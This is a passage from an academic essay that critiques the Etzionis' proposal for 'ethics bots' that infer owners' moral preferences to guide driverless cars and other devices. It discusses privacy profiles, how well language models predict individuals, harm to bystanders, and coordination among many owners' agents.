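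The program stores ratings rather than the act of taking fruit, so it can apply the disposition in other settings. Donati and colleagues imagine a digital assistant that holds its owner's place in an electronic queue and could swap places with a person in a wheelchair. The assistant looks for a stored disposition with a similar setting and similarly rated options, and it swaps if its owner chose the option most like swapping. The model doesn't specify how to measure the similarity of settings, though one suggestion is to count the features that differ. It also doesn't specify what to do when nothing matches, in which case the assistant might do nothing or choose at random.

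The consistency check can discard answers given for sensible reasons. Someone who takes the fruit for a hungry neighbour might give ratings of 5, 1, 1 and 3. The program would discard this answer because its score is 6/13, or 0.46. The check would tend to exclude people with unusual motives, whom a standard setting is least likely to suit. The designer must also rate how well an action fits the personal experience of someone they have never met. Donati and colleagues say that individual ratings could replace the shared ones, but someone would have to collect those too.

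The check can also be too lenient. In the queue example, swapping has ratings of (4, 4, 4, 5) and staying put has (4, 4, 2, 2). Compared with each other, the two actions score 12/17, or 0.71. A user who chose to swap but gave reasons that exactly matched staying put would pass the same threshold.

The model also assumes that people behave consistently in similar situations, which Liu and colleagues would reject. Donati and colleagues recognise that this assumption may sometimes be false. When a helpful person acts selfishly, they presume that something interfered with the person's helpful disposition. That is sometimes true, but a program that treated every exception this way could never detect that it had misjudged its owner. Donati and colleagues report no trial with users, so nobody yet knows how often the model's choices would match its owner's.

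### The easy case of privacy

The Etzionis concede that it may be very hard to determine what a person considers fair. They think privacy preferences are easier to determine, because most people belong to one of three types that the privacy researcher Alan Westin described. Fundamentalists guard their information, pragmatists share it if they get enough in return, and the unconcerned do not mind sharing it. The Etzionis suggest that fundamentalists can be recognised because they use several email addresses and change their passwords often.

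Westin derived the types from people's attitudes rather than from such behaviour. His index uses three questions, such as whether consumers have lost all control over how companies use their information. People who give the privacy-minded answer to all three are fundamentalists, those who give it to none are unconcerned, and everyone else is a pragmatist. The Etzionis' easy case therefore depends on stated attitudes, which they consider inferior evidence.

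The types also predict poorly. For *Would a privacy fundamentalist sell their DNA for $1000* (2014), Woodruff, Pihur and colleagues surveyed 884 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker considered three of 20 scenarios. In one, a marketing company offers $1,000 and free genetic testing in exchange for the rights to all of a person's medical records. The researchers found no correlation between a worker's type and their stated likelihood of accepting in any scenario. Describing specific good or bad consequences made no difference. The survey measured intentions rather than actions, but Woodruff and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the types failed to predict what personal details people disclosed online.

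The Etzionis could welcome this as further proof that attitudes are a poor guide, and argue that a bot would do better by observing conduct. Perhaps it would, but Westin's types give no reason to think this would be easy. Behaviour is ambiguous too, since some people have a second email address for work and change their passwords because their employer insists. Woodruff and colleagues note that general attitudes are unlikely to predict behaviour in specific contexts. *Measuring Privacy* similarly argues that much of the apparent conflict between what people say and do about privacy disappears once a survey specifies the context. If so, what people say may be more reliable than the Etzionis suppose, if the question is specific enough.

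Work within a single area looks more promising. *Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society* (2022), also from EXOSOUL, used data about fitness apps and found that general questions were suitable for sorting users and recommending privacy settings. Its system recommends settings, so a user can reject a bad suggestion before it does harm.

### Predictions by language models

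The Etzionis wrote before large language models, which can take in a long description of a person and predict how that person would respond to a new question. Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, tested whether such models can predict an individual's moral choices. They collected dilemmas from psychological research and Reddit, and asked people in six languages to choose between two actions in each. The participants also completed questionnaires about their moral and cultural values. Three language models then predicted which action a person had chosen, given cues such as that person's values. The participants' choices split almost evenly between the two actions, so a model could not score well just by picking the more popular one. Kumar and Jurgens report that moral context helped the models, but that more specialised approaches were still critically needed.

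*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested how accurately language models predict people's attitudes and intentions, not only moral ones. The researchers gave the models each person's answers to more than 500 questions and asked them to answer new questions as that person would. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share misinformation, the average correlation with the person's real answers was 0.20, so the predictions accounted for roughly 4% (0.20 squared) of the differences between people. They were only modestly more accurate than predictions the same model made with no personal information.

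An earlier experiment had a much better result. Its models used two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people and achieved 85% relative accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion poll. Relative accuracy is the model's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the model would have matched 68%. Some of those matches would come from predicting what most people think, which wouldn't raise a correlation across individuals.

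The distinction matters because language models can closely match the average person. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the average values that ten models expressed in scenarios correlated at 0.99 with those of the human participants. But the correlations between pairs of participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, so a bot that reproduced the average would serve some owners well and others very badly. A high correlation can also hide errors. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which two OpenAI models predicted the average moral ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. The newer model was GPT-4o, from 2024, and current models may do better.

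None of these experiments gave a model a record of what people had done, so they did not test the Etzionis' central claim. A bot with years of records of a person's purchases and journeys might outperform one with 500 survey answers.

### When a weak bot is better than none

The Etzionis expect critics to say that this is beyond AI, and to point out that programs that recommend books and films had not done well at a simpler task. They reply that predictions about AI swing between hype and despair, that they see no reason in principle why ethics bots would be impossible, and that the best test is to try to build some. In the meantime, they think even a weak bot is better than none.

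Without a bot, owners get the maker's default, and a good default can easily be better than a weak bot. In the EXOSOUL pilot, 10 of the 88 respondents said they would give money to Wikipedia when it asked. If their answers are accurate, a financial program that never donated would suit the other 78, or 89%. A bot that decided for each owner would have to be right more than 89% of the time to make fewer mistakes than that program. A weak bot is most useful where opinion divides evenly, as in Kumar and Jurgens's dilemmas, because it only has to do slightly better than chance to improve on a default.

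Counting mistakes is enough only if they are equally serious. A car that wrongly turns its engine off at a stop sign briefly irritates its owner, who can correct the mistake. A program that wrongly releases its owner's medical records does damage that no override can undo, and the owner may not find out for years. For medical records, a cautious default would be better than a bot that was right most of the time. A bot could also ask its owner when it was unsure, which would bring back some of the work that the Etzionis wanted to spare people, but far less than a full menu would.

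The Etzionis add that the approximation will improve with the technology. It probably will improve as a prediction of what people do. With better data, the bot could predict with near certainty that the golfer will play next Sunday, but he would still have to tell it whether he thinks he should be in church.

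## Whether a device should follow its owner's morals

Even if an ethics bot could infer its owner's preferences perfectly, other people would have to live with what the owner's devices did. The Etzionis' argument rests on the premise that the owner's preferences should decide whatever the law leaves open. They largely assumed this in 2016 and defended it a year later in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*.

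Etzioni and Etzioni argue that a car is a tool, not a moral agent. In their view, a car that learns to speed has malfunctioned, and people may reprogram it without wronging it, whereas rewiring the brain of a person who speeds would be horrifying. Since the car has no moral views to respect, people have to guide it. The Etzionis think driverless cars can fit into the existing division between law and individual choice. The law would bind them as it binds other cars, and their owners' values would settle what the law leaves open.

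The claim that cars are tools doesn't establish whether the owner, the designer or the town whose streets they use should guide them. The Etzionis choose the owner because they think society has already forbidden whatever it considers significantly harmful and left individuals free to decide the rest.

### What the law permits

The Etzionis consider an owner who speeds in school zones. They say the ethics bot would not instruct the car to speed there, because the law sets the limit and the bot applies only to choices the law leaves open. They add that society draws this line "rightly or wrongly", so they do not assume the law is always wise.

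This answer works for speeding, but not for an owner who drives past a school at exactly the speed limit, in the rain, as children are coming out. Many legal systems also require drivers to take reasonable care, which might cover the case. But a car could meet that requirement only if something judged how much care the situation called for, and the Etzionis had hoped that machines could follow the law instead of making such judgements.

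The pedestrian example raises a similar difficulty, since the owner's respect for others determines how much extra room the car leaves. Leaving less room saves the owner a few seconds but puts the pedestrian at risk. The owner is therefore deciding how much danger someone else will face, and that choice can cause harm even when it is legal.

The law may also permit something only because people rarely did it, so legislators never considered whether it was harmful. Almost no driver would circle the block for three hours to avoid a parking fee, because it would waste three hours. An empty driverless car could circle all afternoon and add to traffic.

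The Etzionis reply that societies constantly change what they regulate. That is reasonable if the owner's authority lasts only until the law addresses the issue. But the law can be slow even when the problem is well known. Germany led the world in regulating self-driving cars with its Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, yet Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

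### People outside the car

The philosopher Patrick Lin raised the problem of bystanders two years before the Etzionis proposed the ethics bot. In *Here's a Terrible Idea*, Lin (2014) discusses a setting, much like the ethical knob, that lets customers choose whose safety their cars put first in a crash. He objects that such a setting merely passes responsibility from the manufacturer to the customer, and that any injury the customer could foresee may be, in an important sense, premeditated. An owner who chose a setting months earlier has decided in advance whom to put at risk, unlike a driver who swerves in panic.

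Lin was writing about crashes in which someone must be hurt, which the Etzionis treat separately. But the objection also applies to how much room a car leaves for pedestrians, and here an ethics bot may be worse than a setting. A customer who selects "protect me first" knows what they have chosen, but an ethics bot's owner may never have thought about how much room to leave, because the bot inferred this from their other behaviour. If the car then hits someone, the owner didn't plan the injury or really make the decision that led to it. The Etzionis would hold owners, programmers and manufacturers liable for harm, which might compensate the victim but would not settle who had decided to take the risk.

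*Self-driving cars need adjustable ethics set by owners*, a reply to Lin in The Conversation, cites a survey in which 44% of respondents wanted to choose how their car would behave in an emergency. About 33% preferred lawmakers to decide, and 12% preferred the carmaker. This shows that many people want the choice, but not that they are entitled to it. Someone who wants to choose for their own car may also not want their neighbours to have the same choice.

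A better defence is that letting owners choose might save bystanders' lives. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan about buying a driverless car. The car could be programmed to save the most lives in a crash, its occupants or pedestrians. In both countries, people were more willing to buy one if they could choose the program than if every car had to follow the same one. Their choices were not always selfish, as the Japanese participants preferred to save pedestrians.

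Suppose driverless cars prevent 90% of road deaths, and a country would have 1,000 a year if people did all the driving. If half the cars are driverless, about 550 people die, 500 in crashes involving human drivers and 50 in driverless crashes. If letting owners choose the settings raises the driverless share to 60%, the total falls to 460. This saves 90 lives, more than the 60 still lost in driverless crashes, so even very selfish settings could not cancel the benefit.

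This argument depends on people buying as they say they would. Takaguchi and colleagues asked only about hypothetical purchases and told participants to ignore legal liability and privacy. The benefit would disappear once nearly everyone had a driverless car. The argument also gives little support to owner choice about idling or queueing, unless those settings put people off buying too.

### When every owner has a bot

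Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that people want other people's cars to minimise total harm but their own to protect them. According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, 76% of participants preferred cars that would save the most lives. But on a scale of one to 100, they rated their willingness to buy a car that protected them and their families at 50, and one that would sacrifice them at 19.

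Etzioni and Etzioni cite this experiment as a reason for carmakers not to follow the majority. Yet the result would be much the same if everyone had an ethics bot that followed such preferences. Each person would get the car they wanted for themselves but share the road with cars they did not want others to have.

The problem can also arise in ordinary traffic. Suppose ten cars are approaching the same exit. Pushing in saves a car's owner two minutes but delays each of the other nine owners by 20 seconds. An owner who cares only about their own time does better by pushing in, whatever the others do. But if all ten push in, each gains two minutes and loses three (nine times 20 seconds), so everyone is a minute worse off than if they had all waited.

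The Etzionis could reply that an ethics bot follows its owner's moral preferences, and that many people wait their turn even when pushing in would save time. But some people wait only if others do. In a town where everyone pushes in, a bot would see such a person push in too, and would not detect that they would gladly accept a rule against it.

Ethics bots might solve this problem by communicating and agreeing to take turns. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides some evidence on how well AI agents do this. The researchers tested five AI models in 77 scenarios where people with different goals shared something scarce. In each scenario, they compared using a separate agent for each person with using one coordinator for everybody. Even when the separate agents could message each other, they produced worse results for the group than the coordinator in all four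 settings.

The table gives results for one model, Claude Opus 5, in three of the settings. The figures for the computing budget and the software queue are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the percentage of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who had to make way.

| Shared resource | Separate agents | One coordinator | Separate agents with extra instructions or a leader |
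|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | Better than the coordinator in groups of 4 and 8 |
| Queue for software changes | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Clinic appointments | 70.5% | 84.3% | 95.3% |

The fourth setting, in which groups shared a food order or a booking, is closest to everyday life. One person in each group made a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured these requests about twice as often as the separate agents did. When a team run ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request 94–99% of the time, but had the message in view at that moment only 47–67% of the time. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Claude Opus 5's previously failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they just ran them again.

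Paliskara and colleagues tested agents that carried out tasks, not ethics bots that followed moral profiles, and their coordinator had the advantage of seeing everyone's requests. The results suggest that loyalty to one person need not cause the problem, since separate agents did well once they had suitable common rules. But these rules covered matters the law usually doesn't regulate, such as whose work goes first. Owners who wanted their bots to cooperate would need to agree on similar rules, so their individual preferences could not settle everything outside the law.

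If many ethics bots run on the same model, they may also behave too much alike, even when their owners have different values. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared warning led AI agents to make the same poor choice of road without communicating.

### What owners do and what they ought to do

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, say that "values" can mean either what people happen to prefer or ethical principles that one can defend. A machine can learn people's preferences by observing them, but it cannot learn from those preferences alone what anyone ought to do. One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began posting racist messages after some of them did.

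They are criticising machine learning in general, not the ethics bot. Etzioni and Etzioni make the same objection to cars that learn from drivers. They say these cars would learn "what is common" and not what is ethical, and so might speed, tailgate and engage in road rage. The Etzionis think the objection does not apply to the ethics bot because it handles only what the law leaves open. That rules out speeding, but the bot could still learn to cut into queues, and a bad habit is no more ethical when it comes from one driver than when it comes from most drivers.

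The Etzionis could better answer that if the owner is entitled to decide, the case for an ethics bot doesn't require showing that the owner's conduct is right. A secretary may likewise type a rude but lawful letter without agreeing with it. Kim and colleagues accept that a general premise, such as that machines ought to have our values no matter what, could let us infer what machines should do from what people do, but they ask what would justify that premise. The objection therefore doesn't refute the case for ethics bots, though that case depends heavily on the owner's authority.

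That authority covers an owner's decisions, which may differ from the owner's habits. Kim and colleagues describe research on people who act against their own moral beliefs without noticing, for example through unconscious prejudice. A driver may sincerely reject racism but leave Black pedestrians less room than white ones. A bot that learned from this driving would reproduce the prejudice, although the driver never decided to discriminate and would be appalled to find out. If a bot should follow its owner because the owner has the right to decide, it cannot rely mainly on behaviour and must also find out what the owner would endorse.

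Some owners would endorse the prejudice. John, a racist in an example of Klincewicz's, might refuse to stop for a stranded Chinese motorist. On the Etzionis' premise, his car may also drive past if the law allows John to. But one can accept that John is free to drive past and still deny that a manufacturer should sell him a car that sorts motorists by race, because his freedom doesn't oblige anyone else to help him.

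Kim and colleagues propose combining observation with independently defended principles. Each principle provides a test for a plan of action, and data about the world show whether the plan passes. A plan to leave some pedestrians less room because of their race would presumably fail, no matter how many drivers followed it. This approach would protect people better than copying the owner, but someone would have to choose the principles. The Etzionis doubted that anyone could choose them for every car.

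### Judgement, praise and shame

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man, Adam, who must decide whether doctors should keep treating his comatose father. If they stop, his father's organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on the work of professional ethicists, follows its suggestion and sleeps soundly. Sparrow thinks this is a caricature of moral reasoning. Adam can have someone else calculate his mortgage, but he cannot hand over responsibility for a moral decision, and any remorse he later feels will be for his own choice.

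Sparrow criticises machines that reason about ethics or advise people on it. An ethics bot would at least use Adam's own values instead of the experts'. But Adam may not know what he values here until he has thought it through, and a record of his past conduct cannot do that thinking for him. The objection has much less force at a stop sign, where most people would be glad not to deliberate.

Leaving many small decisions to machines might still weaken people's moral skills. Formosa and Ryan discuss this worry, known as "moral deskilling", in *Making Moral Machines*. They answer that it depends on which tasks people hand over and how often, and that people would still exercise judgement in their relationships and in choosing how to live. They expect people to keep some decisions for themselves, such as how to vote. The worry applies more strongly to the Etzionis' proposal, because in 2016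 they included voting among the choices that ethics bots could help with.

A communitarian has a further reason to worry, because communities also shape personal choices, which Etzioni and Etzioni call "socially fostered". People commend a driver who stops for a stranded motorist and may shame one who does not, although the driver makes the final decision. But this pressure works only on someone who can feel it, and the Etzionis describe cars as tools that feel neither pain nor shame. When a driverless car cuts into a queue, its owner may be asleep and not notice the other drivers' disapproval.

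The community could criticise the owner later if it knew that the car was following the owner's values, but the Etzionis expect many owners to encrypt their bots. If the bot compared its owner with others in the community, as suggested, the comparison might prompt some private shame, but only in owners who asked for it. Owners could instead publish parts of their profiles, which would give neighbours something definite to praise or criticise. That would suit a communitarian better, but owners would give up considerable privacy.

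### Rare crashes and artificial moral agents

The Etzionis think crashes in which a car must choose its victim are a poor guide to everyday ethics. They point out that American roads had only 77 injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, and few of those crashes can have involved such a choice. If neither the law nor the ethics bot covers a situation, they would have the car choose at random which party to harm. No-fault insurance, which pays victims without proof of who was to blame, would cover the injuries.

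If the choice is random, nobody has targeted the victim, which answers Lin's main concern. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* also rejects both settings chosen by owners and settings imposed on everyone. But a random choice can kill more people. If a car must hit either five people or one, and everyone it hits dies, a coin toss kills three on average, while always choosing the smaller group kills one. The Etzionis object to simply counting people, because most of us do not value a 95-year-old with terminal cancer and a child equally. That may be a reason to consider other factors along with the numbers, but it is hardly a reason to choose at random.

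Formosa and Ryan think that such cases call for artificial moral agents. They are answering *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), in which van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that machines need safety features, not morals. A lift door, for example, needs only a sensor that stops it closing on people. Formosa and Ryan agree about simple machines, but reply that designing for safety does not settle whose safety comes first, and that a car in an emergency has no time to ask a human. Safety can also conflict with other values, as when a patient refuses medicine that a care robot is supposed to give. Formosa and Ryan would count even a car that swerves towards the smaller group to maximise happiness as a very simple moral agent.

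Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, reply that such a machine is not a moral agent because it chooses only the means to a goal that people have set. They add that people do not have to put it on the road. For the ethics bot, who sets the car's goal matters more than whether the car counts as an agent. Formosa and Ryan leave open whether users, manufacturers or regulators should set that goal.

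The Etzionis do not fully settle this question for crashes either. They say that if a rare situation keeps recurring, people will need to update either the law or the ethics bot. Updating the law would leave the decision with the community, but updating the bot could let an owner determine who gets hurt by choosing to be protected first, and Lin's objection would apply again. If that is unacceptable in a crash, owners should not have complete control over how close their cars pass to pedestrians either, since that also puts other people at risk, though the risk is smaller.
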